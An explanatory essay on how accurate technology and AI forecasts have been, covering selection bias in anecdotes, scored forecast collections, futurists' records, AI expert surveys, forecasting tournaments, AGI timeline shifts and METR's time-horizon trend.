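Suppose experts have confidently said 1,000 times that some technology was impossible or a long way off. If 1% of these denials were wrong, the record should contain about ten failures, and the probability that it contains at least four is about 0.99. If 50% were wrong, it should contain about 500, and at least four are practically certain. A writer who looks for four failures will therefore almost always find them at either error rate. A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the higher one from 50% to only 50.3% after hearing about the four failures.

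Four denials drawn at random would be far better evidence. If 1% of denials are wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If half are wrong, the chance is 0.5⁴, or one in 16. Finding all four wrong would therefore be about six million times as likely at the higher rate.

In a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting*, Michael Aird compares experts who are right 99% of the time with experts who are right 1% of the time. He guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky either looked for cases that supported their points or already knew of some because other people had looked for them.

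The calculation assumes the searcher can find every failure. If people have forgotten half of them, the chance of finding four at the 1% rate drops to about 74%, which makes the stories slightly better evidence. Invented quotations make the stories worse evidence, because even if experts were never wrong, a searcher could fill a list with foolish remarks nobody made. Aird could trace only one of the two flight quotations he checked.

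The size of the record matters more than either of these. If experts had made only 100 denials, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, a searcher would have about a 2% chance of finding four failures. Finding four would favour the 50% rate over the 1% rate by more than 50 to one. So hand-picked cases can be strong evidence if the searcher had few cases to pick from.

### What hand-picked cases can still show

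A single failure refutes the claim that experts are never wrong when they call a technology impossible. Aird thought many people start out believing something close to this, and that the famous cases should change their minds. Ord's warning against betting our lives on experts' denials depends on little more than the fact that experts are sometimes wrong.

One of Aird's readers defended small samples with an example from the book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone who has no idea how heavy a gram is can learn roughly what jelly babies weigh by weighing one. Aird agreed, but replied that how people choose a sample matters more here than its size. Weighing the heaviest jelly baby from a thousand packets, instead of a random one, would give a poor estimate of what the rest weigh.

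Daniel Kokotajlo made a stronger reply. He argued that the aeroplane and nuclear weapons both took almost the whole world by surprise. If both are among the 100 most important inventions, the next important invention has at least a 2% chance of doing the same. He thought both might make the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%. Aird accepted the point for inventions as important as AGI, but not for technology in general.

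This 2% minimum is only as reliable as the list. People may rank nuclear weapons so highly partly because they arrived so suddenly, which would bias the list towards surprises. The argument also concerns what surprised the public, not what experts denied, and newspapers had discussed atomic bombs in 1939. Still, the true figure could be far higher, since the argument doesn't cover the other 98 inventions.

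Kokotajlo also suggested a fairer sample, which was AI Impacts' collection of cases where a technology suddenly broke with its past trend. A researcher could check how much each case surprised experts at the time. These cases might still be more surprising than average, but AI Impacts didn't choose them to make forecasters look bad.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closer to a base rate. It compared predictions Americans made in those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of no change did not do significantly better or worse than predictions of change. If experts' denials were right 99% of the time, it would be odd for predictions of no change to do so poorly, though the two aren't the same. Technical expertise also made little difference to accuracy.

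### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

A researcher can avoid the selection effect by grading every item in a complete list of old forecasts. The best-known such list appears in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting. It contains 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last 33 years of the century.

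Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experienced technologists to grade the list independently. The grades were 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for plain wrong and 5 for "What were they thinking?" An innovation counted as a success if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45% succeeded, according to Muehlhauser (2017).

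The four best grades went to cheap, high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. The four worst went to human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence.

Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computing and communications had succeeded, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributes this to computers and communications equipment already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and continuing to do so. A forecaster could extend those trends without knowing how engineers would keep them going, but had no comparable trend to extend for human hibernation.

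Predictions of thinking machines from the same decade, such as Simon's, failed badly even though they were also about computers. The likely difference is that the cost of computing was falling along a measurable trend, while nobody had a similar measure of progress towards general intelligence. Good forecasts of how widely businesses would use computers are therefore weak evidence that people could forecast what computers would be able to think about.

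Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that responsible people could be found to argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. Muehlhauser prefers to read this as a chance above 83% for each of the 100 innovations, though he also considers a milder reading of perhaps 65% to 90% for most of them. He bases the higher figure on a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Those are odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, and the innovations on the main list were supposed to be likelier than that.

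If Kahn and Wiener had given every innovation a 90% chance, their average Brier score would have been about 0.45. Giving each one 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better), so a reader who took their confidence at face value would have done worse than one who ignored it. Their list still contained useful information, since it was much more accurate in some fields than in others.

The 45% figure combines two questions, whether each innovation was possible and whether it arrived by 2000, so "not yet" and "just wrong" both count as failures. Some items were also too vague to grade well. The judges disagreed widely about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", for example, because almost any new exercise might count.

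### Forecasts that named a year

Fye and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test of timing. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had a ten-year horizon, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Their research firm had analysed 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. About 38% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did. They concluded that the long-range forecasts had done worse than random guesses. They set aside forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers because they had so few.

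Open Philanthropy then paid the same firm for a larger study of long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 reports, including *The Year 2000*, published between 1964 and 2000. All were for at least ten years ahead, and they covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Researchers were able to check 435 of them, and 152 of those, or 35%, succeeded under the same 30% rule. The success rate for the technology forecasts was similar, at 37%.

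| Method behind the forecast | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend without measuring it | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Trend extrapolation did best, which agrees with Albright's explanation for computing. The poor result for experts is less informative than it looks, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. Those experts may have been unusually bad, or their questions unusually hard. Some of their predictions were also very odd. For example, they expected the army to have a light, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although American soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

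Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that longer forecasts were no less accurate. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. The 30% rule helps to explain why the rate stayed level, since it allows larger errors in longer forecasts. Someone predicted in 1972 that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level in about 2005, within the 8.4 years the rule allows for a 28-year forecast. A ten-year forecast that was five years off would have failed. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a sharp decline, so the rule can't account for the difference between the two studies. Open Philanthropy had picked its reports partly for their analytical rigour, which may have made the longer forecasts more accurate.

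Mullins also reported that long-range forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early. However, researchers can measure an error in years only when the event has happened, as it had for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. The result therefore excludes a forecast that an invention would arrive in 1990 if it still doesn't exist, even though that forecast was certainly too early. The analysis also left out 12 failed forecasts because they had missed by more than 23 years. These exclusions may help explain why the result differs from the record of AI's founders, who were mostly too early.

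Nobody could check 43% of the usable forecasts. The overall success rate would be 20% if all of these had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but a precise figure like 35% overstates how much the researchers knew.

### The missing baseline

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were, since anyone can score 100% by predicting that the sun will rise. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives this as one reason he learned so little from scored collections, including the one he had commissioned. A good baseline would be a poll of educated people from the same year on the same questions, or a simple extension of the past trend, but decades later researchers can rarely find either.

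Mullins tried to calculate a baseline instead. In this model, each event happens at some point within 59 years, and a guesser picks horizons between 1 and 36 years at random. The average allowance under the 30% rule is then 11 or 12 years wide, and a random guess succeeds about 21% of the time. Muehlhauser finds both this baseline and the one Fye and colleagues used unconvincing. An obvious weakness of Mullins's model is that it assumes every event will eventually happen, while someone forecasting human hibernation has to judge whether it will happen at all.

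Even if we accept the baseline, we can't conclude that every method beats guessing. The statistical test checked only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method is better. Experts passed even though they succeeded 17% of the time in the trimmed sample, below the 21% baseline, because the shortfall could have been bad luck.

A small study of mental health care had a much clearer baseline. In 1981 its forecasters said which of 18 developments would happen within 30 years and which would not, and they were right about 13. Someone flipping a coin would get 13 or more right only about 5% of the time. This is decent evidence of some skill, though someone who assumed that most things stay the same might also do better than chance.

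Vague wording makes difficulty even harder to judge. The RAND experts of 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it only did well on IQ tests, or only beat people at chess. A grader could defend calling the forecast a success, because Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, or a failure, because no machine could match people across most intellectual work by 2000.

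### Military technology in 2020

The highest score comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts about 2020 from five authors or groups who wrote between 1991 and 2000. One source was a novel by an army intelligence officer. They reduced the forecasts to 81 short statements, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided". Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

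As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did better. The 38 statements about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Statements about line-of-sight weapons, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, averaged only 0.50.

Part of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found comes from what counts as success. Kott and Perconti required only a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental deployment, in any technologically developed country, at any time up to 2020. If a weapon forecast in 1995 for 2020 had arrived in 2005, they would have counted the forecast as a success, but it would have failed under the 30% rule. The Army scientists could also give partial credit.

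The choice and wording of statements also mattered. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague to grade, and they removed caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". They also kept predictions that contradicted each other, so some had to be wrong however skilled the forecasters were. For example, one statement says that an aerial gunship will carry an electromagnetic gun, and another says that no ground or air platform will have one.

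They offer two other ways to score the same 81 statements. If statements that were at least half true count as successes, the success rate is 81%. If statements count whenever they pointed to a line of research that had advanced and still looked promising, it is 89%. The last measure is useful to someone who funds laboratories, but too generous for a commander who needed the weapon in 2020.

There is no baseline here either. One of the 81 statements says that a combat aircraft will use tilting rotors, but the American V-22, which has them, first flew in 1989, before any of the five sources appeared. Someone who just listed the projects under way in the 1990s might have scored quite well. The forecasts still have some value, because many projects fail, but 20 to 30 years of foresight may be less impressive than it sounds.

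The collections also measure different combinations of the four questions, so ranking them by success rate would be misleading.

| Collection | Horizon | Success rate | Which of the four questions it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Checked by 1976 | Under 50% | Mixed, but with technology and effects compared |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | About 45% | Whether and when combined, with some form and use |
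| 300 technology forecasts for the Defense Department | Mostly up to 20 years | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Mainly when |
| 435 forecasts from long-range reports | 10 years or more | 35% | Mainly when, including when population or output would reach a given level |
| 81 statements about military technology | 20 to 30 years | 76% on average | Mainly whether, by a deadline, with some form |

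Only the oldest collection, Wise's, compares forecasts of technology with forecasts of its effects. Wise found that the forecasts of effects were significantly less accurate, which supports the impression Muehlhauser had formed from reading old predictions. Kott and Perconti chose to leave out forecasts of how armies would fight in 2020, although they thought many of these were very good. We therefore can't use their 76% figure to judge whether people who foresee a weapon also foresee how it will change war.

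### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people who think about the distant future are any good at it. In 2022 he paid a small research group called Arb to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of the genre, without checking how well their predictions had turned out. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored their stories. He counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

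Karnofsky reports that 44% of Asimov's predictions were right, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. These figures exclude every prediction that Arb judged ambiguous or a near miss, and including those predictions changes the scores considerably.

| Writer | Near misses and ambiguous cases left out | Counted as wrong | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 54% |
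| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's successes were often specific. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to read documents and books. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did much worse. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Only one of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions with a clear result was right. Some of his successes were safe predictions, such as that nobody would travel through time.

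Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. He thinks people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish mainly because they sounded so sure. Today's AI forecasters put much more work into their estimates than the novelists did, so he expects them to do at least as well.

Spicer notes in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that the programmer Dan Luu disputes evaluations like this one. Luu graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and those with enough clear predictions to grade scored very low. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10% and Ray Kurzweil 7%. Luu counted a prediction as correct only if it was true as written, and he didn't grade statements that something "may" happen, since these can't be wrong. He objected that Arb had given credit for some such statements, and even for a series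 of questions about computers in sport.

How accurate Kurzweil's predictions appear depends heavily on who grades them. Admirers credit him with 86%, a figure from one of his own reviews. Luu took a list that one of those admirers had cited for that figure and judged four of the 59 predictions he could grade correct, or 7%. Volunteers' verdicts on his predictions for 2009 were 42% favourable. For his 2019 predictions, Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false and that unfavourable verdicts outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one. These lists overlap only in part, and the 20-year predictions do seem to have been worse than the ten-year ones, but differences between the lists can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 7% and 86%.

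The volunteers' grades can also be totaled in more than one way. Karnofsky added up all the individual grades. Luu averaged the grades for each of the 105 predictions for 2019 and found that only three were closest to "true". Averaging is the better way to count correct predictions, because volunteers skipped some predictions, and adding up every grade gives more weight to those that more volunteers graded. But averaging can be harsh, since a prediction that half the graders call true and half call weakly true may miss the top grade.

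Two graders can score the same prediction differently even when they use the same scale. Spicer had a language model grade predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov on Arb's scale of right, wrong or in between. Arb's graders also scored ten of these predictions, and the model agreed with them on seven. This is a tiny test, and Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer together, so agreement may be lower without that adjustment.

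Scoring rules don't fully explain why Luu and Karnofsky disagree. They were partly describing different people, since Luu accepts that the three novelists did much better than his futurists even after he corrects for near misses. They also had different questions, as Karnofsky wanted to know whether the predictions pointed in useful directions and Luu wanted to know whether anyone could rely on them as stated. A forecaster who is right a third of the time can be useful to someone deciding whether to think about a technology at all, but someone who has to build a factory for a particular year needs a forecast they can rely on as stated.

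The overall percentages don't reflect how difficult the predictions were. Luu noticed that most of Kurzweil's few successes were safe, such as the prediction that no economic collapse would stop growth, while his bold predictions failed. By contrast, Karnofsky found that Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right. That is better evidence of foresight than Asimov's overall score of 44%, although the people who rated the difficulty already knew the outcomes. Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for what would count as "fine".

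Luu also looked for people with better records and found some in software companies, including Microsoft executives in the 1990s. They knew their subject in detail and criticised their own past mistakes. But he had picked them from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison. Many people in the 1990s knew a lot about software, and those who predicted its future badly are less likely to come to mind.

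### Forecasts that nobody made

A forecaster's score drops when she predicts something that doesn't happen, but not when she fails to mention something important that does. Suppose a report names ten future inventions and eight of them appear, so it scores 80%. If 40 equally important inventions appeared in the same period, including those eight, the report missed 32 of them, and its score is still 80%.

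Kott and Perconti did not try to count the military technologies that had appeared by 2020 without any of their five sources predicting them. They consider this a far more serious limitation of their study than the difficulty of grading vague statements, and they point out that it affects most research on technology forecasts. An army that fails to foresee a weapon may lose a war to it, which is worse than wasting money on a weapon that never works.

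Scored collections of forecasts sometimes show a missed event indirectly. Mullins found several forecasts about the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia that were hard to check because the countries no longer existed. The Soviet breakup was one of the largest events of the period, but it appears in a table of scores only as a problem with the data.

To count the technologies that forecasters missed, researchers would have to choose the forecasters first and then check how many of the important technologies of 2020 those people had predicted. If they instead started with the technologies and searched older forecasts for each one, the selection effect would be reversed and forecasters would look better than they were. With enough old books to search, researchers could probably find someone who had predicted almost anything, just as a writer with 1,000 denials to search can find four that were wrong.

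This limits what we can learn from the scores about the toolmaker, who made no forecasts about missiles and so would have no score. The collections show that people who have the idea of a technology can often judge whether it will arrive, but less often when. They can't show how many important technologies nobody had thought of.

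## Forecasts of AI progress since 2016 checked against events

Most of the scored collections of forecasts cover inventions in general, and their graders had to pick predictions out of old books and reports. Since 2016, researchers have asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters for dates and probabilities. Some of those dates have now passed, so these forecasts can be checked with less dispute about what the forecasters meant.

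### Thirty-two milestones for AI

In 2016 Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, ranging from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. About 21% of the people she contacted responded, or 352 researchers. For each milestone, they estimated the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the experts' median answers with events in 2023. He counted six milestones that came earlier than they expected and six that came later or were overdue, and he thought they had got the overall pace "just right". For example, they correctly expected AI to write high school history essays in 2023.

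Alexander's 2023 count was provisional because 19 of the 32 median dates were 2026 or later, so those milestones could be early or still open but not yet late. All six early milestones came from this group. His tables are also inconsistent about two of the six. The first table lists transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved, while the later ones list them as open.

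Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and 740 researchers, most of them new. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the new median dates. These were not nine separate errors, although together they make the forecasts look much worse than the earlier ones. AI had reached three of the nine before the survey began, including playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which a program managed in 2019 and the respondents expected in 2027. It reached another five at once when OpenAI released ChatGPT, about three months after the survey. The median answers had put those five four to ten years away.

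ChatGPT accounts for most of the second panel's failure, but also for much of the 2016 panel's success. If OpenAI had released it in 2028, and nobody else had built anything similar, all five milestones would have come later than the 2016 panel forecast.

Alexander suspects that many experts name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. The answers cluster on round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years ahead. The typical date moved three years later between the surveys. It should have stayed the same if the experts had learned nothing new, and moved six years later if they always named the same number of years.

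The biggest exceptions were in mathematics. The median date for proving new theorems fit for top journals moved from 2066 to 2037, and the date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027. Even the revised date for theorems was too late. In November 2026, 40 years before the date forecast in 2016, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, a result well above the survey's standard. The result was formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Andreas Maier describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The Putnam date of 2027 is unlikely to prove too early, since AI reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

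The experts were also wrong about the order in which AI would reach the milestones. In 2016 they expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, 46 years before it proved publishable theorems, but it still hadn't beaten them in 2023. Nine milestones that AI had not reached by 2023 had a median forecast date of 2026, including assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometres. The experts had therefore expected AI to assemble any Lego set 40 years before it proved publishable theorems. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order of the milestones, so using the survey to predict which human abilities AI would match first would have been little better than guessing.

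### The forecasting tournament of 2022

AI researchers may know their subject without having much practice at giving probabilities. Superforecasters have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests but often aren't experts in the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups in a tournament the institute ran in 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity. The answers to 38 of the questions are now known.

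Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
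| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier penalty of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a penalty of 0.84. Both groups would have done better to answer 50%, which favors neither outcome and has a penalty of 0.25.

The results are good evidence that both groups misjudged how quickly language models would improve, but much weaker evidence about how well they use probabilities in general, because the four failures should not count as independent. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of four unrelated events, all four will happen about once in 10,000 tries. But if the events all depend on one cause, such as faster improvement in language models, all four might happen about once in ten tries.

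The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate technology, and it would be wrong to move all their dates earlier.

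Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Unlike most of the older collections, the tournament had useful baselines. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

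The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups underestimated short-run AI progress, so 1% looks low, but the tournament's results don't show how much higher it should be.

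### How the dates for AGI moved

In their surveys, Grace and colleagues also asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Separately, after questions about particular occupations, they asked when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They repeated both questions in 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2016 medians in the table come from Alexander and the later ones from Sarma and colleagues.

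| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap makes little sense. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second question requires economic deployment as well as capability. But its wording asks only whether such machines could exist, so deployment can't explain the difference. (Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND review, and researchers checked and revised it.)

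Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never worked out an answer and made one up when asked. Perhaps few people who build vision programs or robot arms have settled opinions about the end of human labour. The list of occupations before the second question may also have made respondents think of particular difficulties, such as replacing a surgeon, that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

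This makes any single median date nearly useless for planning. Changes in the answers to the same question are better evidence. From 2016 to 2022, the first date hardly moved and the second moved later by 26 years. Over the next year, which included the release of ChatGPT, the first moved earlier by 13 years and the second by 48. The experts clearly learned something that year, but ChatGPT, which changed their minds, was only a few months from release when they answered in 2022.

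Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make scored forecasts, has tried to solve the problem of wording with detailed tests. When Alexander wrote, its easier AGI question asked for a system that could pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one asked for a system that could give expert answers on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also included a Turing test. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on questions like these had fallen from 50 years to five by 2025, even where the system has to control a robot. These requirements are much clearer than "every task", but a system that could do most intellectual work might still fail the harder test because it couldn't assemble the Lego set.

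The forecaster Vasco Grilo examined 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the prediction site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecasts beat Laplace's rule, which estimates chances from past successes and failures, by 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 points on those about AI. The AI forecasts were therefore informative, but less so than the others. Most Metaculus questions concern the next month or year, so this record is weak evidence that its longer-range forecasts are reliable.

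Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think the agreement strengthens the signal because the methods are independent. But the people using these methods saw many of the same advances in language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn on separate information. By the rule of iterated expectations, which Taleb cites, forecasters who could have predicted that their dates would keep getting earlier should already have moved them.

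The newest panel gives later dates than most of these markets and models. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026, but it defined the milestone differently, as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both medians assume that the milestone arrives this century, and they would be later if they allowed for the chance that it doesn't. The superforecasters' 2047 matches Grace's median for every task only by coincidence, since Grace's question includes physical work and sets a different standard.

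### Grading *AI 2027* and other dated predictions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario with enough numbers to check against events. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and develops into superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Shane Legg's forecast was lopsided in the same way. If nothing like the scenario happens in 2027, its date will be wrong, but the forecasters' probabilities may still have been reasonable.

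The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 early the next year. Its report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concluded that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. To get this figure, the group averaged the results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

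The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario was broadly right that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

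The group then used the 65% figure to stretch the rest of the timetable. The start of 2027 was 21 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months of progress takes about 32 months, so events the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would happen in late 2027. This calculation assumes that the pace stays at 65%, but in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

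Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts got later during 2025, then earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. His co-author Eli Lifland, who uses the same model and evidence, gave a median of January 2030 in August, with a 10% chance of it happening after October 2070. Their medians are about two years apart, but they disagree much more about how long it might take if progress stalls.

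Informed people's forecasts are often wrong even a year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Since the publishers choose their own questions and grade themselves, we can't compare these rates directly with the 35% that Mullins found for long-range forecasts.

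### Extending METR's trend

The best forecasts in both the older collections and the 2022 tournament extended a measured trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to provide the kind of measure that Simon and Minsky lacked.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software and research, and then had AI models attempt the same ones. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that would take a person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

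From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is easy to extend, but a forecaster has to choose which part of the line to extend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also puts the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and from that starting point the three rates lead to very different forecasts.

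| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon a year later | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two weeks of full-time work, and 1,570 hours is about nine months. Someone who uses only recent data will notice a change of pace sooner but will also mistake more random variation for a change. The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and 131 days on the newer set.

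The measure also became less precise as models improved. METR's newer set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's range for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans nearly four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. It had become hard to find tasks the model couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though it did only four reliably.

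It was unclear at first whether the pace had changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, accepted the faster rate but predicted that it would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for the training method behind these models.

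In November 2026 METR reported a further change of pace at Anthropic, where it had spent eleven weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this estimate, a forecaster who extended the earlier trend in October 2025 would have predicted just over half the progress that Anthropic's models made in the next year.

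METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up by helping with the research. This kind of change breaks a trend, since the earlier data come from a time when people did nearly all the work. Popper warned that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and AI may be changing the conditions behind its own progress. If so, extending even the newer, faster trend will give dates that are too late.

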